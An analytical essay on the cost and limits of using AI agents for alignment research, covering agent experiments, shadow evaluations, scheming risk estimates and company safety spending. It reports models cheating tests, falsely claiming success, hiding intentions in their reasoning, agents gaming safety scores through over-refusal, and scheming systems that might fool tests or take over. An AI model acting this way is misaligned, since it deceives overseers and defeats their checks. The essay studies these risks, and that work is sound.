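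Anthropic's staff and fellows produced both sets of results with Anthropic's own models, which is a reason for outsiders to repeat them. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication yet. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reuses the April set-up to study how agents sway each other's research, but it uses stored scores because it wasn't studying the results themselves. Both Anthropic teams have released their code, so if prices haven't changed much, a donor could fund a rerun of the April experiment for about $18,000 plus somebody's time.

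### From small models to production models

A method that works on a small open-weight model is useful mainly if it also works on the models that people use. After the April experiment, Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The technical post identifies the method tested in the trial as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the method with a PGR of 0.97 was apparently never part of the trial. Anthropic's announcement nevertheless described the tested method as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed.

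The method that failed estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own preference between the two replies. On Anthropic's production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspected they had measured the preferences badly, because they had asked the model for a one-letter answer without letting it reason first. One unsuccessful trial isn't strong evidence that such methods can't transfer. Still, the researchers thought that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they work with, so a donor who funds research on small models should expect some of the results not to carry over to larger ones.

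The August study avoided the transfer problem by letting an agent work on a large model from the start. The researchers took an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a version saved before most of Anthropic's alignment training. They asked Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, to fix all ten faults at once by writing training data. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

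This is the most encouraging result for people who hope that each generation of AI systems can help align the next, but it has some large gaps. The agent improved its data against the same kind of Petri audit that supplied the final score, so the 65% may be inflated. The researchers didn't check whether the gains would persist after further training on other tasks. Anthropic called the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but that claim does not appear in the paper. The production procedure also has to address far more than ten faults.

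An outside donor couldn't have bought this experiment, because only Anthropic has early checkpoints of Claude. The nearest equivalent would be to set agents to work on a large open-weight model, as Chen and colleagues did with models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. Their agents reduced all ten measured faults in both models. On Petri's ten-point scale, where 10 is worst, the larger model's average score fell from 6.5 to 4.3.

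The agents found that refusing more requests was an easy way to look safer. On the smaller of these two models, the highest-scoring solution closed 48% of the gap, but the researchers rejected it because the model had become too quick to refuse harmless requests. The best solution that passed every check closed 22%. (The score also rewards improving more of the ten faults.)

### What happens without a score

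Much of alignment research has no benchmark to measure progress against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), for example, describes a research programme whose final product is a probability that the next model isn't secretly working against its developers. The best available test of AI systems on less structured work is shadow evaluation, the method used in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators give an agent the main question from a good paper that isn't public yet, so the agent can't look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the paper, who have spent months on the same problem, then review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

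They tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was relevant to alignment and came from a team that included AISI researchers. It was about whether people could break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control those traits by changing the model's parameters. The other paper was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable.

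An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on tokens, and GPU time for experiments. The original authors rejected both of its papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents were good at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed crashed servers and used hundreds of GPU-hours with little help. Most of the colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers also liked the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas.

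The agents struggled when an idea didn't work at once. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on ambitious ideas within ten hours and then wrote long papers about negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. AI reviewers made many of the same points that human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their token budget unused, so a larger grant would not have helped much.

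Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The team saw most of the same faults, including experiments too small to settle the question and the lack of a new contribution.

Two rejections are weak evidence of the agents' success rate. The colleagues surveyed before the experiment gave the agents a median 30% chance of a favourable review. If that was right and the two projects were independent, both would fail about half the time. The detailed reviews and logs are better evidence than the number of rejections, because the same mistakes kept appearing.

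The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence. They disclosed this, published the reviews, and released the logs for the paper that has since become public.

The choice of models is a more important limitation for a donor looking ahead, because stronger ones were on sale by the autumn of 2026. The team planned to test some of these, but it could not properly test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities at frontier AI research. A donor who pays for the most capable public model may therefore not get the one that is best at research.

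### Why $4, $22 and $150 an hour aren't comparable

Three hourly figures come up in discussions of AI research labour, and they cover different things.

| Hourly figure | What it pays for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $22 per AAR, April study | Tokens and the compute for experiments | People's time to set up and check the work |
| $4 per AAR, August study | The agent's tokens | Chips for experiments, and people's time |
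| $150 per person, August study | A human researcher's pay | Chips for testing their ideas |

An agent in the main August experiments also needed a chip to train models on, so we can't conclude that AARs became more than five times cheaper between April and August. At October's H100 price of $2.77 an hour, using a chip continuously would have brought the total cost to about $7 an hour, or slightly more with the newer H200s that the agents used.

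Chips become the main expense when the experiments are bigger. In the August work on large models, twelve agents had eight H100s each for seven days. At the same rental price, the chips would cost about $44,700 and the agents' tokens about $8,100, or $26 per AAR-hour altogether, before grading. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the researchers scored 227 submissions with 548 simulated conversations each, or about 124,000 conversations. If each conversation cost even ten cents, which is a guess, grading would add about $12,400.

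So the cost of this kind of research depends much more on chip rents than on token prices. The donor also pays people to choose and check benchmarks, and neither study gives the cost of that work.

### What a useful result costs

In the April experiment, the human researchers' 112 hours would have cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, nearly as much as the $18,000 spent on agents. The totals were close because the agents worked about seven times as many hours at about a seventh of the hourly cost. The agents were still the better purchase for a donor who wanted a high PGR, since they reached 0.97 and the humans reached 0.23. But the $18,000 had bought no measurable improvement in Claude Sonnet 4 by the end of the one trial.

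The August searches look much cheaper. Five agents working for 48 hours, at $4 per agent per hour, use $960 of tokens, less than the $1,200 cost of one person for eight hours. This is an excellent price for a well-defined fault in a small model, even after adding the cost of the chips.

But more searching may not improve safety much. For two of the faults, Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on methods from different parts of the rankings. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on the ten-point scale, a method near the middle of the rankings lowered this to 5.4, and the top-ranked method lowered it to 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The team audited only four methods per fault and wasn't sure that the benefits level off. If they do, the second half of a search mostly improves benchmark scores.

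The search on the 72-billion-parameter model found its best solution 80 hours before it ended, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. At $26 per AAR-hour, the rest of the search cost about $25,000. Nobody could have known in advance when to stop, so a donor has to count that money as part of the solution's cost.

For open-ended research, the cost of a useful result depends mostly on the success rate and on how long people spend checking. The agents in the two main shadow evaluations used roughly $1,100 of tokens each. If an expert spends two days reviewing a paper at $150 an hour, the review costs $2,400. Suppose one attempt in ten produced a paper worth accepting. By the earlier formula for the cost of a completed task, each accepted paper would cost

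($1,100 + $2,400) / 0.1 = $35,000

before paying for any chips. Free tokens would only bring this down to $24,000. Raising the success rate from one in ten to one in five would halve the whole cost, so a donor would gain more from a model with better judgement than from a cheaper one.

Until such a model is available, AARs may be most useful to a researcher who already has a good question and needs the experiments done. The earlier guess was that a new study takes at least 300 hours of people's time, or $29,000 at the Anthropic fellows' rate. An agent that needed 300 hours to do the engineering would cost $6,600, at $22 an hour including compute. The researcher would still have to choose the data, notice when an experiment was too small to settle anything, and decide when to abandon an idea, all of which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly.

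## Which alignment questions are hard to hand over to AI researchers?

The agents in the shadow evaluations were good at running experiments and bad at judging what the results were worth. Better models may fix a lot of this. But some researchers think part of alignment research will stay hard to hand over even to much better models, because people can't reliably tell whether that work is good.

Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of AISI made this case in May 2026 in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They consider a popular plan in which researchers use today's AI agents to help align the next, slightly stronger generation. That generation does the same for its successor, and people hand over more of the work each time, until the agents can align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. At every step, somebody has to estimate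 the probability that the next model is scheming, which means secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is too optimistic, a company may deploy a dangerous model and even use it for the next round of research.

Research agents might also sabotage this work deliberately, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Jan Leike, the former co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, introduced the distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which depend on judgement. Proving a theorem or coding an experiment somebody else has designed is crisp, while working out what a research paper implies is fuzzy.

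Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Nobody can write down exact rules for whether a photo contains a bus, but people can nearly always tell. AI systems have become decent writers partly because human readers give fairly reliable feedback. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks "for which human judgement is systematically flawed". If developers train an AI system on human approval of its work on these tasks, it learns those flaws too.

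Alignment research has several tasks like this. Developers can't test a model by putting it in charge of something where it could do enormous harm. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, readings from inside the network and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the behaviour they care about. Somebody also has to combine the results into one estimate of risk and decide which research is worth doing next.

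Scientists have often recovered from bad judgement, and a field can survive a lot of it if it keeps testing its ideas against the world. Most physicists in the 19th century, for example, believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. Physicists dropped the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note to AISI colleagues, Charlie Griffin (2026) explained why alignment researchers may not get this kind of correction. It's often hard to get feedback that is both safe and direct. For example, testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may not show whether it cures people, while giving it to a patient is far more informative but may kill them.

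Researchers who are trying to make AI systems more capable can usually get direct feedback safely. If an idea is bad, the benchmark score doesn't rise or the product doesn't make money, and the company tries something else. The most direct test of an alignment method would be to build a superintelligence with it and see whether there's a catastrophe. Griffin thinks the crux is whether researchers can find alignment tasks that give reasonably safe and reasonably direct feedback.

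If AI researchers can't take over these questions, fast progress may be worse for alignment than it looks. AI labour would speed up capabilities research, where results are easy to measure, while the need for human judgement would hold up alignment research. More alignment work would get done, but it might still arrive too late for the models that needed it.

### Why AI mistakes may be harder to catch

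Human research also contains undetected errors, so we need a reason to expect worse from AI systems. The most convincing reason Bowkis and colleagues give is that developers train agents on human approval, which teaches the agents to avoid mistakes that reviewers notice but not those that reviewers miss.

Suppose 100 AI-written papers contain 20 obvious errors and 5 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find about 18 errors and miss 6 or 7. The developer then trains the AIs on this feedback, and the next 100 papers contain only 2 obvious errors but still 5 subtle ones. The reviewers now find about 2 errors and miss about 5. The number they find has fallen by almost 90%, while the number they miss has fallen by less than 30%.

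The papers in this invented example are better, but reviewers may think they have improved much more than they have. AI-written work would contain more hidden errors than human work only if training did something worse, such as rewarding agents for making weak results look strong.

Existing models show signs of this. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, according to figures their developers published in April 2026. Impossible tasks probably exaggerate the problem, and people can still catch most of this behaviour fairly easily. But these models were dishonest even when a computer could check their work, which isn't a good sign for research that nobody can check.

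AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent building a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. This is easy to fix, but a reviewer used to human colleagues might not think to look for it. Models can also sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could recognise a test from details that a reviewer would never check.

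All this is harder because agents can write far more papers than people can read carefully, and hurried reviewers catch fewer mistakes. Agents will probably also start to invent their own measures of success, and a flaw in one measure will then affect all the later research that tries to improve results on it.

Bowkis and colleagues also think that aligning superintelligence might depend on arguments people can't follow at all. This claim is more speculative, since people could still follow the strangest ideas from the April AAR experiment.

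### Ten papers with one assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound when judged alone. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, AI agents write ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model isn't scheming. But all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, for example that a model acts like one of the human-like characters it learned to imitate in training. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

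As a made-up example, suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that the new model is scheming. Each paper reports one test, which an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes 30% of the time. The new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass them all about six times in a million, so the probability that the model is scheming falls from 20% to about 1 in 680,000.

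Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model would pass every test. A scheming model then passes all ten tests about 10% of the time. The probability that the new model is scheming is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 2.4%

or about 1 in 41. Someone who treated the papers as independent would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 16,000.

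A donor could pay for another ninety papers of the same kind, and the risk would still be 2.4%. But one further test that didn't depend on the theory, and that a scheming model also passed 30% of the time, would reduce the risk to 0.7%.

The case for buying AI labour relies on how easily a funder can run a thousand copies of a good researcher. Those copies have the same parameters and training, so they are likely to have the same blind spots. Human researchers also share blind spots, since they read the same papers and learn the same methods, but they aren't copies of one another. Using models from several companies would help somewhat, though the companies train on much of the same text.

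One reader of the paper objected that people will know AI-written research contains many mistakes, even if they don't know where, and will trust all of it less. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones.

This seems likely to happen to some extent, and it makes a catastrophe less likely. But it also wastes a lot of a donor's money, because research that nobody trusts is worth little even when it is correct. The effect on the value of a dollar is much like that of a lower f, the share of output that is sound.

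### Starting with what people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes these problems seriously but thinks there is "a real shot" at solving them. He would start by automating the research that people can evaluate well.

He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they only have to see whether a number went up, as in the AAR experiments. In what he calls normal science, they have to interpret the results, but they can test an interpretation with more experiments or check the maths. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they can only think and argue. Relativity wasn't conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could test its predictions.

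A lot of alignment research is normal science. One of Carlsmith's examples is a study that trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide the intentions but kept cheating. Other researchers can repeat an experiment like this, change parts of it and look inside the model, all much faster than a biologist can repeat an experiment on mice.

Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual alignment research, which includes working out how AI systems might become dangerous, planning an overall strategy, and arguing that a particular system is safe. He hopes AI agents can first do a huge amount of checkable research, including research on how to check the rest.

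For example, researchers could ask physicists from other fields to reproduce recent string theory results with the help of an AI system that hasn't seen those results. Specialists already know the answers, so this would show whether the physicists can get reliable work out of an AI system in a subject they can't judge for themselves. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them. A donor could pay for experiments like these now, and they don't obviously require access to unreleased models.

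Carlsmith is aiming for AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and could then help align stronger systems. He is cautiously optimistic that developing these AI researchers won't require major conceptual advances. But he accepts that someone will still have to combine many kinds of evidence to judge whether these systems are safe, and that this is partly conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the worst mistakes to occur there. The disagreement is largely about whether people can do this work without much AI help.

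#### Hoping that skill carries over

If people can't grade the work they care about, they can train AI systems on similar work that they can grade. Suppose researchers can grade easy and medium physics problems but not hard ones. They can train a model on the easy problems and test it on the medium ones, which gives them some evidence about how it will do on the hard ones.

It's harder to find an alignment equivalent of an easy physics problem. Developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the training is only as trustworthy as the tests it uses, unless researchers gain a much better understanding of how skills carry over from one task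 to another.

#### Getting AI help with checking

AI systems can also help people check work that is too hard for them to check alone. Researchers call this scalable oversight. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges the point their disagreement depends on. Other methods break a hard question into easier ones.

Both sides have doubts about how far splitting up a task can help. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary gig workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even with the job split into small pieces and AI systems debating the difficult points. Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the smaller questions to remain fuzzy, such as how relevant one experiment is to one model. It's also unclear how to combine the answers when they are uncertain and correlated, as in the ten-paper example.

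Practical experience with debate is limited. In a 2026 planning note for his team, *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa reported that work on debate at Google DeepMind was going slowly, even though the team was very strong and had access to automation. One unexpected problem was that the debate juries were too correlated.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies that capture most of what the collection showed, so that people have much less to read. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, so researchers could measure how much information had been lost. Nobody knows yet whether this works, but it would be sensible to fund.

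#### Moving people to evaluations

Anthropic researchers concluded from their April AAR experiment that the main bottleneck is moving "from proposing and executing ideas to designing evals", the evaluations that show whether an idea worked. The August study supported much the same division of labour. The April researchers also hoped that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let agents work on problems that have no score, since people could then train agents even with unreliable feedback.

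Having people design the tests and agents do the search is probably right for faults that a test can capture. But designing a good test for scheming is a hard, fuzzy problem, and Anthropic called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" when it announced the August results. People who design evaluations have more influence over the research than people who try out methods one at a time, so their mistakes do more damage.

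### What if experiments miss the core difficulty?

Some sceptics wouldn't pay for many of these experiments, however cheap they became. They think the dangerous case is an AI system that could take over the world if it tried, and that nobody can safely test what such a system would do if it had a real opportunity to take over. A weaker model may behave well only because it has no better option. And if researchers keep changing a model until their tests stop finding problems, they may have hidden the problems instead of fixing them.

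Other sceptics compare alignment to building rockets. Rocket engineers need to understand their machines very well because the forces involved are so extreme. They think aligning a superintelligence requires a similarly deep understanding of minds and values, which more experiments on chatbots won't provide.

Carlsmith replies that people often predict behaviour in situations they haven't observed. If he knows Bob well, he can be confident before handing Bob a butcher's knife that Bob won't stab him with it. He also doubts that engineers learned to build rockets or nuclear reactors from theories that nobody could test.

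The rocket reply seems stronger to me than the knife reply would seem to most sceptics, because people have thousands of years of experience with humans and knives.

 The first superintelligence would have no such record, and Carlsmith agrees that a system able to fool its tests is a crucial problem.

The research organisation Sequent, since renamed Resolution, was founded partly because of this worry. Irving, Alex HT and colleagues wrote in its launch post, *Sequent* (2026), that AI companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to provide confidence in alignment before somebody trains a superintelligence. The organisation wants more theory but is also investing heavily in automation, because it expects theory to help people decide which automated research is promising.

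If the sceptics are right, a donor gains little from cheaper experiments. For this kind of research, v would be close to zero in the formula for λ, the marginal value of money. AI labour might still be worth buying for theoretical work.

Africa tentatively expected AI to automate well-defined mathematical work 6 to 12 months later than ordinary machine-learning experiments, based on benchmark scores from March 2026. The best models solved about half the problems in the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of hard maths problems, and did about as well on a demanding software-engineering test. On the hardest tier, the best score had risen from about 10% to 37.5% in a few months, so the lag may not last.

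But FrontierMath problems are already fully stated, and Africa thought the main bottleneck was turning a vague worry into a precise question. Three of the five research agendas he looked at had not found the right precise questions. He expected AI systems to make people perhaps twice as productive at finding them, with no bigger jump for at least 18 months.

### What a bottleneck does to the value of money

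A simple model shows why this matters so much to a donor. Let H be the amount of human work, such as choosing questions and judging results, and let A be the amount of AI work, such as coding and running experiments. Research output is

Y = (0.5/H + 0.5/A)^(−1)

This is like a project with two stages, one that takes people 0.5/H months and one that takes AI systems 0.5/A months. Y is the number of projects finished per month. If H and A are both 1, Y is 1. If H stays at 1, people still need half a month for their stage even with unlimited AI work, so Y can't rise above 2.

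If AI systems could also do the human part, either kind of work could easily replace the other, and output might be Y = 0.5H + 0.5A. The table compares the two cases when H stays at 1.

| AI work (A) | Output with a human bottleneck | Output with easy substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 50.5 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

Suppose AI work becomes ten times cheaper and funders keep spending the same amount on it, so A rises from 1 to 10. With easy substitution, the next dollar spent on AI work does ten times as much good as before. With a human bottleneck, that dollar still buys ten times as much AI work, but each unit adds only about a thirtieth as much output, so the dollar does about a third as much good as before.

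A dollar spent on human work, however, now does 3.3 times as much good. Cheap AI labour can raise the marginal value of money even with a bottleneck, but only for a donor who can find good people to hire.

In this model, the best ratio of AI work to human work is the square root of the ratio of their prices:

A/H = √(price of human work / price of AI work)

As a rough illustration, suppose an hour of work by a researcher or an agent counts as one unit. If a researcher costs $150 an hour and an agent costs $22, the donor should buy about 2.6 agent-hours for every researcher-hour, and 72% of the money goes to researchers. If the agent's cost falls to $7 an hour, the donor should buy more agent-hours, but the share spent on researchers rises to 82%.

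The model may underestimate how much AI labour can add. If people were needed for only a tenth of the work instead of half, unlimited AI work would raise output tenfold. AI could also speed up the human part. If it made people twice as productive, as Africa expected for turning worries into precise questions, the limit on output in the original example would rise from twofold to fourfold.

Carlsmith also points out that human review doesn't have to hold up research. Agents could keep working while people read the results and step in only when they find a problem. But if the agents produce ten times as much as people can read, either most of the work goes unread or people have to trust an AI system to choose what they read.

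Good reviewers are scarce. They mostly come from the same small group of experienced researchers whose time limited the field's growth before. Paying these researchers to review work instead of producing it, or hiring people to take over their other duties, may be quicker than training new reviewers.

Africa recommended that funders stop paying people to do well-specified technical work and invest heavily in researchers with good judgement and in tools that let them direct more AI work. He had low confidence in the advice to hire many such researchers. Still, one good reviewer can be worth a lot of compute. If an expert finds in two days that the ten papers share an assumption, that is more useful than another ninety papers that share it too.

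## Would outside money add to what AI companies already do?

Since outside money adds little to research that AI companies would do anyway, people who distrust the companies have a better reason to fund alignment research than people who trust them.

### Why would a company choose alignment?

Several plans for building superintelligence safely, including those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, rely on AI systems to speed up alignment research before those systems become dangerous. In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, Michael Dickens, who modelled hedging against AI progress, questioned whether companies would use them this way. He pointed out that AI companies already employ many human researchers and assign most of them to capabilities, and he expects them to divide up their AI researchers in the same way. The first company to build human-level AI would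 probably have a rival only months behind, so it could still say that it had to prioritise capabilities to keep up.

Companies might become more cautious once their systems are nearly dangerous. Dickens would find this easier to believe if companies were putting safety first now. Commercial pressure may also grow. *AI safety has 12 months left* predicts that AI companies will care more about pleasing shareholders and less about the researchers who build the models once they go public.

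One commenter replied that a company might not have to change its priorities. If it keeps spending 5% of its resources on alignment, that 5% will produce much more research later than it does now, so alignment might keep pace with capabilities. Alignment might even advance faster, because safety research seems to need more labour and less compute. Few safety experiments cost nearly as much as training a frontier model, and theoretical work may need no chips at all. A chip shortage would therefore slow capabilities research more than safety research.

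Dickens agreed that 5% might be enough but thought it probably wouldn't be. He also noted that Anthropic says it has to build frontier models to do safety research on them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety research needs little compute. Some safety research could use almost any amount of compute. Anthropic's interpretability researchers wrote that finding every feature (a pattern of activity that represents some concept) in Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model did.

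### The safety tax

Some writers call the extra effort needed to keep a technology safe its safety tax. With most technologies, progress doesn't change how easily people can make that effort. Better solar panels, for example, don't help anyone do safety research. But AI systems can help with both safety and capabilities research as they improve, so AI's safety tax depends on which kind of research they automate faster.

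Suppose a company needs to spend 5% of its research budget on safety before automation. Automation then multiplies the output of each dollar by a for safety research and by b for capabilities research. If the company still needs the same ratio of safety output to capabilities output, the share it must spend on safety is

b / (b + 19a)

| Gain in capabilities research (b) | Gain in safety research (a) | Safety share needed |
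|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 5% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3 times | 10 times | 1.6% |

The commenter's constant 5% is enough in the top row, provided stronger systems don't need proportionally more safety work. The middle row seems more likely at first, because capabilities researchers have better benchmarks for their agents to work on.

The tax may be highest when AI systems are mildly or moderately superintelligent. Weaker systems have fewer ways to cause a catastrophe. By the time much stronger systems arrive, AI researchers may be good at automating every field, and they will have had a lot of practice at alignment. In between, capabilities work could be far more automated than safety work.

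A company that stuck to 5% when it needed 15% would leave a large gap for donors to fill. But the donors' AI labour, like the company's, would be only three times as productive at safety research instead of ten times.

### What companies spend on safety

Outsiders used to estimate companies' safety effort from staff numbers or publications. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify research by title. This method measures what companies publish better than what they spend.

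In September 2026, Anthropic published data on its compute use in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20 went to safety. For research and development driven by AI, the share was about 12%. That difference fits the claim that safety research relies more on labour, although one week at one company isn't much evidence.

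Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that Anthropic considers both estimates conservative. It also warned that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends mostly on people. Anthropic decided what counted as safety but plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. The donor's $10 billion a year is about 1.4% of that. Most of the companies' spending has nothing to do with alignment, so it is more useful to compare the donor's budget with their safety compute.

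Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic probably had more than a million. If Anthropic had exactly a million in July 2026 and used half of them for research and development, 6% of that half would be 30,000 H100s, which would cost about $730 million a year to rent at October's price of $2.77 an hour.

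A different calculation gives a similar answer. According to Business Today, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. If 12% of them worked on safety and each cost $22 an hour, as the AARs did in April, they would cost about $690 million a year in total. The close match is partly luck, since both estimates depend on guesses.

On these figures, $100 million a year would buy about a seventh of the compute Anthropic uses for safety, and $10 billion would buy nearly 14 times what Anthropic uses, if anyone could supply that much. Outsiders now have far less. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, which is free for safety researchers, has 80 A100s, which are older, slower chips. Donors may soon have much more to spend, since about 20% of Anthropic's shares are due to go to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to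 commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

Donors could also try to change how companies use their own compute. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that 25% of compute go to safety by the time models score 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure is loosely based on the share of a nuclear plant's capital costs that goes to safety. If Anthropic raised safety's share of its research compute from 6% to 25%, the extra compute would be worth about $2.3 billion a year on the same assumptions.

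Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a shift of this kind. The model starts with a company that puts 50% of its compute into capabilities, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. If customers give up 11.5% of their services and the company spends most of the extra safety compute early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. The starting probabilities and much of the effect of safety research are assumptions. Still, a campaign that raised a company's safety share by a few percentage points could be a better use of money than funding the same research outside the company, as long as the company kept its word, which OpenAI's 20% pledge gives some reason to doubt.

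### Would companies do less in response?

AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for some safety research. A model that harms customers can damage the brand or bring lawsuits and regulation. In a simple economic model, a company spends on safety until another dollar there would earn no more than it would if spent on capabilities. If a donor then pays for safety work the company would have funded anyway, the company can cut its own spending, leaving total safety spending unchanged.

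Even without a donor, Anthropic would have worked on most of the ten faults in its August AAR study, because customers don't want a model that hallucinates or obeys instructions hidden in a web page.

In the earlier invented example, money was equally valuable in both worlds when v, the value of one more unit of sound research, was about 0.27 in the fast world. If crowding out were the only thing that lowered v, v would fall to that level when companies cut their own work by about 73 cents for every dollar's worth the donor bought.

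Safety effort may also rise and fall in response to incidents. When an AI system does something alarming, companies, governments and the public pay more attention to safety. The extra effort reduces the number of incidents, and attention fades again. A donor who prevents an incident therefore also prevents the effort it would have provoked. On this view, research that makes today's models look safer could even do slight harm by delaying a warning serious enough to produce a treaty.

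OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack supports part of this argument. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the company paused some frontier training and adopted monitoring that used a lot of compute. But an incident may lead a company to do much more to monitor its agents than to work out how to align them.

The thermostat also reacts late and only to visible problems. Fast progress may leave little time between a serious warning and an irreversible disaster, and a model that hides its intentions well might cause no incidents until it is powerful enough to do enormous damage.

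Even people who accept the thermostat argument make exceptions for ambitious alignment research with no immediate commercial use, methods of verifying treaties, and policy advocacy. They also want companies to have strong controls once AI systems could otherwise take over, because nobody can count on learning from an incident at that stage.

#### Safer models, bigger risks

A company might also respond to safety research by building more dangerous systems. Economists call this risk compensation, and the classic example is drivers who drive faster because they have safer cars. *Notes on risk compensation* models a company that does no safety work itself and chooses how far to push capabilities, C, after seeing how much safety work, S, others have done. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), and the company chooses C to maximise

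(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

Here k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe, in the same units as the benefits of capabilities. The company's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k.

If k and S are both 1, the company builds nothing and there is no risk. Doubling S to 2 makes it worthwhile for the company to set C at 1, and the probability of avoiding catastrophe falls to 61%. Doubling S again reduces it to 47%. Safety work backfires here because it leads the company to take a risk it had previously refused.

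The model is extreme because it assumes the company can gain without limit from more capabilities. If those gains are limited, enough safety work eventually reduces the risk, as happened with aircraft. Nobody would have flown much in planes as unreliable as the Wright brothers' first ones, so early improvements probably led to more crashes. Later improvements made flying very safe. The post takes no position on how large the effect is for AI.

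If research shows a company that its safety methods work less well than it thought, the company has a reason to slow down. Research that seems to remove a danger should have the opposite effect. So donors worried about crowding out or risk compensation should give more weight to finding problems than to fixing those companies already know about.

### What companies are unlikely to do themselves

A company can't buy an independent check on itself, because anyone it pays has a reason to go easy on it, and there is plenty to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that AI companies' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with large gaps in what they disclosed about compute.

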